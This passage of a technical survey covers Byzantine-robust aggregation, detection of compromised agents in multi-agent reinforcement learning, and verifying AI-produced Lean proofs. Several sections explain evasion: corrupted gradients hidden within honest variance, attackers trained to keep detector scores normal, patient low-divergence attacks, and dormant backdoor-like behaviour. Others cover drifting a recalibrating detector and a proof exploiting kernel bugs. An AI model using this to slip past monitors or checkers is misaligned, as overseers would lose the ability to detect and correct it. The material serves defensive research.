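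If ten of twenty workers are Byzantine, the inputs could be ten zeros and ten ones. The rule would then have to output both 0 and 1, so robustness always requires an honest majority.

The known rules have proven coefficients well above this minimum. For N = 20 and f = 4:

| Rule | κ is at most |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 2.7 |
| MultiKrum | 4.4 |
| Median of each coordinate | 7.1 |
| Krum | 7.8 |

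The figures for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. MultiKrum averages the gradients with the best Krum scores, here sixteen. Practitioners had long preferred it, but nobody had proved it robust. Bareilles and colleagues also show that some bounds previously considered tight are loose. The table therefore ranks proven bounds, and the true coefficients may be in a different order.

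### When honest workers hold different data

The zeros and ones could come from twenty hospitals that train a model together. In the first case, sixteen honest hospitals treat adults and send 0, while four attackers send 1. In the second, four of the sixteen honest hospitals treat children and have a gradient of 1, while the four attackers send 0 to imitate the hospitals that treat adults. The server receives the same gradients in both cases. If it ignores the four ones, it defeats the attack in the first case but leaves out the children's data in the second.

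Early work mostly avoided this problem by assuming that all workers draw their data from one distribution, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) notes. *Fixing by Mixing* allows differences up to a limit G. For every setting of the model's parameters, the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean must be at most G². The theorem also requires each worker's loss (its measure of the model's error) to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a limited rate L. If the server uses an (f, κ)-robust rule for T steps of size 1/L, and the workers use all their data at each step, it finds a model with

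‖honest gradient‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4LΔ/T.

The honest gradient is the average of the honest workers' gradients, and it is zero where no small adjustment would reduce their average loss. Δ is the most that this loss could fall from its starting value. Longer training shrinks only the second term. A better rule lowers κ, but no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/N) × G² for all such problems.

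A fixed limit G is itself unrealistic, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out. In a simple regression with one parameter θ, one worker's gradient can be θ while another's is always 0, so the difference grows without limit. They therefore allow average squared differences of up to G² + B² × ‖honest gradient‖². Their theorem assumes that G is positive, that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine, and that the honest loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least μ. An algorithm can then guarantee a loss within ε of the minimum only if

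f/N < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) × f/(N − (2 + B²)f) × G².

With four Byzantine workers out of twenty, the middle factor is 1/3 when B² = 0, 1/2 when B² = 1, and 1 when B² = 2. When B² = 3, no algorithm can guarantee anything.

### Exact recovery needs redundancy

The error can disappear if the honest data overlap enough. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, give each node a cost function and seek a point that minimizes the total cost of the honest nodes. They assume that the costs are convex and differentiable, that every group's total cost has a finite minimum, and that N > 2f. Under these assumptions, exact recovery is possible if and only if the costs are redundant, meaning that the total cost of any N − 2f honest nodes has the same minimum points as the total cost of all the honest nodes.

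Sensors that each measure the direction of an object can meet this condition. Each measurement defines a line, and a node's cost is the squared distance from its line. Suppose two of seven sensors are Byzantine and the honest lines cross only at the object. The server looks for a point on at least five of the seven lines. At least three of those five are honest, so the point must be the object.

To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose an algorithm always finds the exact minimum of the honest nodes' total cost. In one run, every node is honest. In another, node 1 is Byzantine but reports the same cost function as before. The server gets the same information in both runs, so it returns the same point x, which therefore minimizes the total cost both with and without node 1. Both totals have zero slope at x, so node 1's own cost, which is the difference between them, also has zero slope there,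 and x is the best point for node 1 alone. The same argument applies to every other node.

Exact recovery therefore requires a single answer that is best for every honest node individually. Hospitals with different patients are unlikely to have such an answer. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) notes that redundancy holds trivially if all nodes' data come from the same distribution. However, finite samples from that distribution will still differ a little.

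Noise also breaks exact redundancy in the sensor example, because the measured lines no longer meet at one point. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021), Liu, Gupta and Vaidya therefore require only a result close to the minimum. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) reports that an approximate form of redundancy is both necessary and sufficient for such a result. Gupta and Vaidya also give a weaker guarantee that requires no redundancy if no cost is negative, but it may leave out the costs of up to f honest nodes.

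### Attacks inside the honest spread

Early defenses were designed to remove gradients far from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that an attacker could do without such large changes:

1. The corrupted workers first compute honest results. From these, the attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every parameter across the workers.
2. The attacker chooses a shift z small enough that some honest workers will probably lie even further from the mean.
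3. All corrupted workers send the same values, μ + zσ for each parameter.

For example, an attacker who controls 24 of 50 workers needs only two more for a majority. The attacker chooses a shift that about two honest workers in fifty would exceed by chance, which gives z = 1.75. The median is then likely to be one of the corrupted values.

In one test, a model that classified small photographs reached an accuracy of 59.6% without an attack. When a fifth of the workers were corrupt and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, accuracy fell relative to that level by 66% with Krum, 45% with the trimmed mean and 52% with Bulyan, a combination of the two. It fell by only 28% with a plain average, because the honest workers diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. Krum did worst because it uses a single worker's gradient, chosen for its closeness to other gradients. The corrupted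 gradients were about as far from the honest ones as the honest ones were from each other, but they were identical to one another and so scored best.

The attack is consistent with the robustness theorem. If Krum selects a corrupted gradient with z = 1, the squared error is about equal to the honest variance, and the coefficient for Krum allows several times that. The theorem limits the error of each step separately, and the attacker repeats the same permitted error every time.

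Later defenses rely on honest noise changing from step to step while the attack keeps pushing in one direction. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi have each worker send a running average of its gradients, known as momentum. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the noise is independent between steps, the noise falls to about 23% of its original standard deviation, so an attacker has to hide in a much narrower range. The server also clips inputs that lie too far from a central point. However, running averages do not remove lasting differences between the workers' data.

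The same three researchers addressed those differences in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). The server averages gradients within random groups, then applies a robust rule to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance among honest inputs, but one Byzantine member corrupts its group's average, so four Byzantine workers out of twenty can corrupt four of the ten averages.

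*Fixing by Mixing* instead replaces each gradient with the average of its N − f nearest neighbors, itself included, and then applies a robust rule. Allouah and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and very different data for each worker. Accuracy was 98% without any attack or defense, and guessing would give about 10%. The table shows the accuracy under the worst of five attacks, one of which was an optimized version of "A Little Is Enough".

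| Rule | Alone | With random groups | With nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median of each coordinate | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

The proofs do not explain this improvement. Mixing changes the proven coefficient from κ to at most 8f/(N − f) × (κ + 1). For Krum with four Byzantine workers out of 17, this raises the bound from 8.7 to 23.8, even though accuracy rose from 10% to 70%. Mixing lowers the bound when Byzantine workers are rare, for example from 6.1 to 1.2 with two out of 100. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) generalizes the mixing step and improves its guarantee, but the coefficient still cannot be smaller than f/(N − 2f).

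### From gradients to texts and actions

Using these methods for agents that write text or take actions requires a way to measure the distance between outputs, an estimate of how much honest outputs vary, and a majority of honest agents.

A rule such as Krum needs only a distance between outputs because it picks one of them. Most of the other rules also need a way to average outputs, and the average of two correct actions can be wrong. For example, two honest agents may steer a vehicle around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. The average of their actions lies in the convex hull of the honest inputs, but it steers the vehicle into the obstacle. Distance can also be misleading for text, because contradictory texts can have similar encodings, as with the instructions for restarting the database. Self-Anchored Consensus replaces the distance with each receiver's own scores.

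The spread among honest gradients comes largely from random sampling, and workers can reduce it with larger samples or momentum. The spread among an agent's honest outputs depends on its task and instructions. In the experiments with semantic agreement, this spread was wide enough to hide corrupted reasoning until a stricter output format narrowed it, as momentum does for gradients. Baruch and colleagues exploited the same weakness by hiding corrupted gradients within the honest spread. Small changes can also do harm in text, where changing one word can reverse the recommended action.

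Reducing the output to a verdict does not solve the problem either. If sixteen of twenty reviewers approve a server change and four reject it, the group has the same problem as the server with sixteen zeros and four ones. The four may be attackers who want to block a repair, or the only reviewers who found the bug.

An honest majority also does not protect against shared mistakes, because robust aggregation keeps the result near the average of the honest outputs even when that average is wrong.

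### Several answers when most nodes are Byzantine

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), dropped the assumption that most nodes are honest. Suppose that only five of twenty nodes are honest and that their outputs lie close together. The other fifteen can form three more clusters of five, each just as tight. Nothing in the outputs shows which cluster is honest, but a method can return all four centers, and one of them will be close to the honest average.

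This approach is called list-decodable learning. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that if a fraction α of the data is honest, there can be about 1/α plausible clusters, so the list needs about that many entries. Byzantine nodes can add wrong candidates but cannot remove the right one. Data that would pull an estimate far from the honest value looks different from the honest data, so the method can put it in a separate cluster.

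Someone still has to choose from the list, and Charikar and colleagues also study a version in which the learner has a small amount of trusted data for making that choice. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019), a relatively small clean dataset was enough to learn successfully even when more than half of the data was corrupt. For the server reviews, the trusted data would be past changes with known outcomes. This data could show which group of reviewers has usually been right, but not whether that group is right about the backup job.

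## Detecting a teammate that departs from expected behavior

Past behavior can also serve as the standard for a single agent. Researchers use it this way for teams of robots or game characters trained by reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. After training, each agent's policy is a fixed neural network, and an honest teammate is one that follows its policy. A witness with that network and a record of everything the agent observed could replay its decisions to check them, as PeerReview does. Teammates usually have neither, so they have to compare the agent's actions with a statistical model of how it normally acts.

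### From a prediction to an alarm

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for agents that choose from a short list of actions. It works as follows:

1. The developers train the team and then freeze its policies.
2. For each pair of agents, they train a predictor on 20,000 episodes (complete runs of the game) of normal play. Its input is what the observing agent has seen so far. Its output is a probability for each action that the teammate might take next.
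3. When the teammate acts, the observer computes a score:
   z = ln(probability of the action taken / probability of the most likely action).
4. The observer averages the scores over a window of recent steps, or over the whole episode.
5. If the average falls below a threshold, the observer raises an alarm.

Suppose the predictor gives probabilities of 0.6 for "left", 0.3 for "right" and 0.1 for "stay". These actions score 0, −0.69 and −1.79. A teammate that follows the predicted probabilities averages −0.39, while one that always stays put averages −1.79, so a threshold of −1 would separate them after enough steps. If the predictor gives all actions the same probability, every action scores 0 and the observer can't tell the two teammates apart.

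Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two StarCraft II battles, on Tag, where three agents chase a fourth, and on a foraging game in which five agents collect food. In one attack, an attacker trained to minimize the team's reward controlled an agent's actions. In the other, the attacker distorted what the agent saw. As in the Token-DiFR tests, a figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores perfectly separate attacked episodes from normal ones.

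| Attack on | StarCraft, 5 agents | StarCraft, 10 agents | Tag | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| Observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft battle, which can last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than ten steps on average and raised false alarms in almost no normal episodes. When the attack began at a random moment, detection took up to about 20 steps.

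These attackers had no information about the detector. Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers that had access to its scores and received a reward for keeping them normal. In most of the games, such an attacker had to do less damage to avoid detection. In the foraging game, however, one did as much damage as the strongest attack, and the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents may see too little of what their teammates see to predict the teammates' actions, or that the game may require such exact cooperation that a small change in one agent's behavior ruins the result.

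### A newer detector for continuous actions

The 2023 detector raises an alarm only when scores are too low. An agent that always takes the most likely action gets a perfect score, so the detector misses it even if the agent's trained policy would vary its actions. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) fixed this problem in a detector for continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints.

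Its predictor outputs a bell curve over the possible actions. The score is minus half the squared distance between the action and the curve's center, with distance measured relative to the curve's spread. If the bell curve is accurate and an action consists of d numbers, an honest teammate's scores average −d/2 in every situation. The observer can therefore check for lasting departures from that average with a method called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). At each step, it adds the latest deviation to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. A second total tracks deviations in the opposite direction. The observer raises an alarm when either total passes a threshold.

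The new tests used Tag and three other games: Multiwalker, in which two-legged robots carry a package together; World Comm, a chase with hiding places; and Pistonball, in which pistons push a ball. The detector separated the strongest attack from normal play almost perfectly (scores of 0.993 to 0.999) and caught it in under five steps at a very low false-alarm rate. In the next table, which covers two weaker attacks, "damage" is the team's loss of reward as a share of its loss under the strongest attack, calculated from the paper's average rewards.

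| Game | Random actions: damage | Random actions: detection | Small changes to actions: damage | Small changes to actions: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 66% | 0.995 | 32% | 0.674 |
| Tag | 91% | 0.843 | 31% | 0.653 |
| World Comm | 66% | 0.677 | 27% | 0.884 |
| Pistonball | 18% | 0.997 | 9% | 0.581 |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. The results in Pistonball fit this conclusion, but in World Comm, random actions did two thirds of the maximum damage and were hard to distinguish from normal play.

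### Acting without knowing who is faulty

The other agents need a way to act while they are still unsure about a teammate, which a detector doesn't provide. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a team to act on its uncertainty. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that the others cannot see. Here the types are "cooperative" and "adversary", and each agent's type stays the same throughout an episode. The adversary's policy minimizes the team's reward. The other agents start with a prior probability for each type and update it as they watch their teammates.

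For example, an agent may start with a 10% belief that a teammate is an adversary. The teammate then walks away from a fight, which a cooperative agent would do 2% of the time and an adversary 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 69%.

Earlier methods mostly trained one policy to do well on average under the prior probabilities, which Li and colleagues call *ex ante* robustness. Their own solution, the *ex interim* robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, uses the updated beliefs. For every history H of observations and actions, the cooperative policy π must maximize

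E[min V_θ(s)],

where θ lists the agents' types, V_θ(s) is the expected future reward from state s, the minimum is over the adversary's policies, and the average is over the types according to their probabilities given H.

Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, although the policies may need to be random. They also prove that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well against the worst adversary as the ex ante one, because beliefs converge on the true types. Under further conditions, their training algorithm converges to an equilibrium.

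But beliefs can converge only if the two types behave differently. An adversary that copies a cooperative agent until the last moment supplies no evidence until then. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of each action under each type, which agents don't know once deployed. Li and colleagues therefore use episodes in which the types are known to train a network that estimates the beliefs. Their method still depends on a model of normal behavior, adds a model of adversarial behavior, and assumes at most one attacker per episode.

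Experiments compared the method with several others under attacks on actions and observations, and with agents that acted at random. Its average reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.81% in a simple matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. Against the worst-case attacker, it did about as well as a version given the true types. In one StarCraft battle, agents with an ex ante policy retreated as if an approaching adversary were coming to help them, which left a badly damaged teammate exposed. With the new method, two badly damaged agents retreated while a healthy one advanced to shield them.

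### How long a careful attacker can stay hidden

The time needed to detect an attacker depends on how much its behavior differs from that of an honest agent. Suppose an honest teammate takes action x with probability h(x), and an attacker takes it with probability a(x). The usual measure of the difference is relative entropy:

D = Σ a(x) × ln(a(x)/h(x)).

An ideal detector that knew both distributions could add up ln(a(x)/h(x)) over the observed actions. The total is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the attacker's distribution explains the actions than the honest one does.

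While the teammate is honest, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1, because each new action multiplies it by a(x)/h(x), which averages Σ h(x) × a(x)/h(x) = 1. By a standard result in probability, the chance that such a ratio *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. The detector can therefore raise an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α) and wrongly accuse an honest teammate with probability at most α. Under attack, the total grows by D per step on average, so an alarm takes about

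ln(1/α) / D steps.

If D = 0.001 and α = 0.0001, this is 9.21/0.001, or about 9,200 steps. Real detectors usually take longer because the attacker's distribution is unknown. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) estimates D at about 3.5 per token for signs that a language model has begun to hallucinate, which gives fewer than three tokens by the same calculation.

The calculation assumes that the attack begins at the first step. CUSUM can handle an unknown starting time, but it will eventually raise a false alarm about an honest teammate. Its operators therefore set γ, the average number of steps between false alarms. Gary Lorden's classical law gives a detection delay of about (ln γ)/D for large γ. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) shows that this law fails when an attacker knows γ and chooses a smaller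 D as γ grows. For D = 0.001 and γ = 10,000, the paper's formula gives about 1,700 steps. If the attacker chooses D = 1/γ, detection takes almost half as long as the average wait for a false alarm, so an alarm is weak evidence of an attack.

A teammate's behavior also depends on its situation. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) describes an extension of the law that handles this by replacing D with an average amount of information per step.

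### Small deviations and their total harm

An attacker with a small D cannot change its behavior much. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two probabilities of any set of actions to √(D/2), which is about 2.2 percentage points for D = 0.001. If no single step can do more than one unit of harm, the attacker adds at most about 0.022 units per step on average.

But a smaller deviation also lasts longer before an alarm. The last column multiplies the limit on harm per step by the time to detection:

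| D | Steps to an alarm (α = 0.0001) | Largest change in probability | Limit on total added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 71% | 6.5 units |
| 0.1 | 92 | 22% | 21 units |
| 0.01 | 921 | 7.1% | 65 units |
| 0.001 | 9,210 | 2.2% | 206 units |

A patient attacker may therefore do more total harm than an aggressive one if the team works together for long enough. In a related model, Ramtin and colleagues find that total damage can grow fastest at the boundary between detectable and undetectable attacks. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies the same trade-off for an attacker that corrupts a public signal that players rely on. The paper's detector limited the losses in a simulated traffic network.

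### One decisive act

A limit on average harm is useful when harm comes in small amounts, such as wasted fuel or slower deliveries, but much less useful when a single action can destroy something irreplaceable.

Suppose an honest agent deletes the only backup by mistake with probability one in a million per step. An attacker can raise this to 226 in a million and otherwise act normally, which gives D = 0.001. Over 9,210 steps, the attacker has an 88% chance of deleting the backup at least once, compared with about 1% for the honest agent. One deletion adds ln(226) ≈ 5.4 to the ideal detector's total, but an alarm requires 9.2, so there may not be enough evidence to trigger an alarm even after the backup is gone.

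Even with a lower threshold, or a rule that raises an alarm after any deletion of a backup, the alarm would come after the deletion. An attacker can also behave exactly like an honest agent until a particular situation arises, much as an undetectable backdoor leaves a model's behavior unchanged until someone supplies the key. D is then zero until the decisive step, so no amount of earlier observation helps.

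Sun and Wang (2026) prove a related limit in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*. In their model, a compromised agent can secretly replace its part of the team's planned action, while the team sees only its own plans, the rewards and the state of the environment. They construct two teams that produce identical records but differ in how much harm the compromised agent could do.

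For example, suppose a team can choose plan A or plan B, and the compromised agent can ruin A in one version of the world and B in the other. If the agent never interferes, both plans succeed every time in both versions, so the team can't tell from the record which plan is safe. Whatever the team does, in at least one version it will rely on the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average. Sun and Wang's result holds even if the team knows which agent is compromised. But if the attacker always does as much damage as it can, its interference reveals what it can do, and their algorithm learns to choose policies that are close to the safest on average.

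### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Testing an agent before deployment has a similar limit. If an agent fails on one input in a thousand, the probability that it passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an agent completes 3,000 trials without failing, we can therefore be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. An agent that fails on one in 2,000 inputs would pass the same test 22% of the time and make about 500 mistakes in a million decisions.

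The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and changes the names in each one a hundred times, the 3,000 trials may provide little more evidence than 30. Seeing no failures in 30 independent trials supports only a failure rate below about 10%.

The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Suppose an agent fails whenever two alarms go off at once, which happens in one test case out of 10,000. It will probably pass the test. During a major outage, two alarms may go off at once in half of all cases, and the agent will then fail half the time. An attacker who knows about the weakness can set off both alarms deliberately.

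### When circumstances change

Changed circumstances also mislead a detector, because an unusual action may be the correct one. Suppose a reviewer of server changes has approved 95% of requests to renew security certificates. Someone then steals the signing keys of the company that issues the certificates. A careful reviewer starts to reject the renewals, and under the scoring rule from 2023 each rejection scores ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.9. A reviewer that doesn't know about the theft keeps approving them and scores 0, the highest possible score.

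One solution is to give the predictor more context. If its input includes the news of the theft, and its training data include similar incidents, it can learn to expect rejections. Without such examples, its prediction is a guess. The developers could instead write a rule for stolen keys, but then they would be specifying what a correct reviewer does.

Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a single bell curve may also fit badly if a teammate's behavior depends on something the observer cannot see. The center of the curve may then lie between two correct actions, as with the vehicle steering around an obstacle. They suggest that a central detector with access to more of the agents' observations may work better in such cases.

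Another reply is to recalibrate the detector on recent behavior. This is unavoidable when developers update a policy, since the predictors learned the old one. But recalibration can also make the detector accept an attack. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when an agent deviates by more than one unit from its estimate of the agent's usual behavior, and after each round it moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward what the agent just did. An attacker that always stays one unit ahead of the estimate shifts it by 0.1 per round, or ten units in a hundred rounds, without triggering an alarm.

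A shared standard is harder to shift. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a detector for language-model agents that compares each agent's activations with a common prototype of normal activity. After each round, it can update the prototype using the agents it judged normal. It makes these updates gradually in case some of those agents were compromised. In the same seven-agent example, where six agents do not move, the attacker can move the shared estimate by at most a sixth of a unit. However, an honest agent with an unusual role may look suspicious.

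Comparing agents can also hint at why their behavior changed. If all seven reviewers start to reject certificates on the same day, the circumstances have probably changed. But a misleading document that all seven read could have the same effect, and if only one reviewer noticed the stolen keys, the comparison would wrongly flag that reviewer.

The standard need not come from past behavior. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* tests whether players in a repeated game are in equilibrium, which means that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The test places imaginary bets against equilibrium, and large winnings are evidence of a deviation. An action can count as evidence only if it is inconsistent with equilibrium, whether or not it is familiar. The test works because the game assigns a payoff to each outcome. For the server reviews, somebody would first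 have to decide what each approval or rejection is worth.

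## Checking results instead of conduct

A detector needs a standard for how an agent should act, but a client that can check the agent's result doesn't need one. Suppose a client asks seven agents to split a 300-digit number into two smaller factors. Even if six of them are broken or hostile and return the same wrong pair, the client can confirm a correct pair from the seventh by multiplying the two numbers. The multiplication provides the evidence from outside the vote that He and Yu found necessary.

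A majority vote needs four correct agents out of seven, while a check needs only one. If each agent finds the factors with probability 0.3, independently of the others, there is a 13% chance that at least four succeed and a 92% chance that at least one does. Shared errors also do less harm with a check, because they make it more likely that no agent finds the answer but cannot cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

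The client in this example decides alone. If several nodes must all adopt the same answer, they still need a consensus protocol, with its limit on the number of faulty nodes, f, because several different answers may pass the check.

### Checking each answer as it arrives

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed this idea for ordinary software in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker doesn't establish that a program is correct in general. It examines one answer at a time. Given a program P that is supposed to compute a function f, and an input x, it may run P on x and on other inputs, and must meet two requirements:

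- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker reports a bug with high probability.

If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may return either verdict. Apart from its calls to P, the checker must also do substantially less work than computing f would take, so it cannot compute the answer a second time, perhaps with the same mistake.

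Rūsiņš Freivalds published a well-known check of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal. If C has a wrong entry in column j, they differ with probability at least one half, because whatever the other entries of r are, at most one of the two possible values of its jth entry makes them equal. A wrong C passes 20 rounds, each with a new random list, with probability below one in a million.

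For n = 10,000, computing the product by the usual method takes a trillion multiplications, while the 20 rounds of checking take about six billion. The program may use any method, as long as it cannot predict r before it returns C.

### Models that prove their own answers

Some answers are hard to check on their own but easy to check with a proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a model to give an answer and then prove it correct by responding to questions from a verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer. Developers write the verifier by hand and prove that it works, so the verifier is an ordinary program with a specification, even though the model is not.

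As a test case, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. A simple proof consists of two whole numbers, −1 and 3, because

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

A verifier can check that 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6 and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side of the equation, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answers 3 instead, it cannot give such a proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

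In general, let F(x) be the correct answer to x. The verifier is sound, with error s, if for *every* input x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover,

Pr[the verifier accepts y] ≤ s.

The prover may know exactly how the verifier works and have unlimited computing power. The guarantee for the model is different. The model is β-self-proving if, for inputs drawn from a particular distribution μ,

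Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer] ≥ β.

Soundness can hold for every input because it depends only on the verifier, whose developers can prove it. Success depends on what the model has learned, and nobody can expect training to produce a model that never fails. Someone who picks unusually hard inputs can make the model fail every time, but the verifier will still reject its wrong answers.

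The soundness error still needs to be small compared with the success rate. Suppose s = 0.001 and a weak model gives a correct, proven answer to 1% of 100,000 questions. The verifier accepts those 1,000 correct answers and may also accept about 99 wrong ones, so up to 9% of accepted answers are wrong. Running the verifier three times with fresh random numbers reduces s to one in a billion.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* notes that any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, although producing the proof may take far too long. Checking a result can be much less work than computing it. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a result for verifiers that question two provers and compare their answers. Apart from reading the input, such a verifier's work grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's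 length. Both provers may be dishonest, provided they can't coordinate their answers during the questioning. But all of these results need a precise definition of F.

### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program called the kernel checks every logical step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days.

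The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof the next day. They established four things:

1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly this statement. Two independent tools compared them.
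4. Every step of the proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda, one of the checkers, went through the complete proof in under 28 minutes.

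None of these checks used information about how Claude works, how often it makes mistakes or how it found the argument, and none required anyone to understand the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Langley (2026) writes of a proof in *We have proof automation now* that, once the statement is correct, "only its existence matters", at least in theory.

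### Trusting the statement

People still had to read the statement, because no checker can tell whether it means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes this statement false. People would discover the mistake when they failed to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement true but too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of that statement will compile.

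The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement more than a year before the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 files are needed only to prove it.

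Other statements are much harder to check. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math proved in Lean in October 2026, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that nobody is known to have checked all of them carefully, and that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 mathematical results that autumn, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

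A valid Lean proof also does not verify the ordinary text published with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and found that the arguments do not correspond. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but the Lean check is not a reason to rely on the written explanation.

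### Trusting the checker

A bug in a proof checker can let a false theorem pass. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and an older version of nanoda accepted it. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one expression, and nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that the proof put there. Developers had fixed nanoda's bug a week before the kernel's came to light.

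De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, because an attacker needs a separate bug for each one. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is more skeptical and reports no known case in which a second checker caught a false proof that the kernel had passed. Both can be right, because a second checker may deter or complicate an attack without catching one.

Proving the checker itself correct is a stronger remedy. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a Lean checker with a proof that it accepts no false theorem. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner explains that the work became urgent because AI models had gotten so good at finding bugs. Some people feared that an agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug in a checker instead, although Breitner had not seen an agent do this without instructions.

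The Lean and Mathlib communities used the checker con-leche on the Riemann proof. If users accept a proof only when every checker does, one sound checker is enough to keep false theorems out. But con-leche's own proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. Errors in the compiler that builds con-leche could also matter. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second version, con-ron, written in Rust so that the two checkers don't depend on the same compiler.

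### When the check is incomplete

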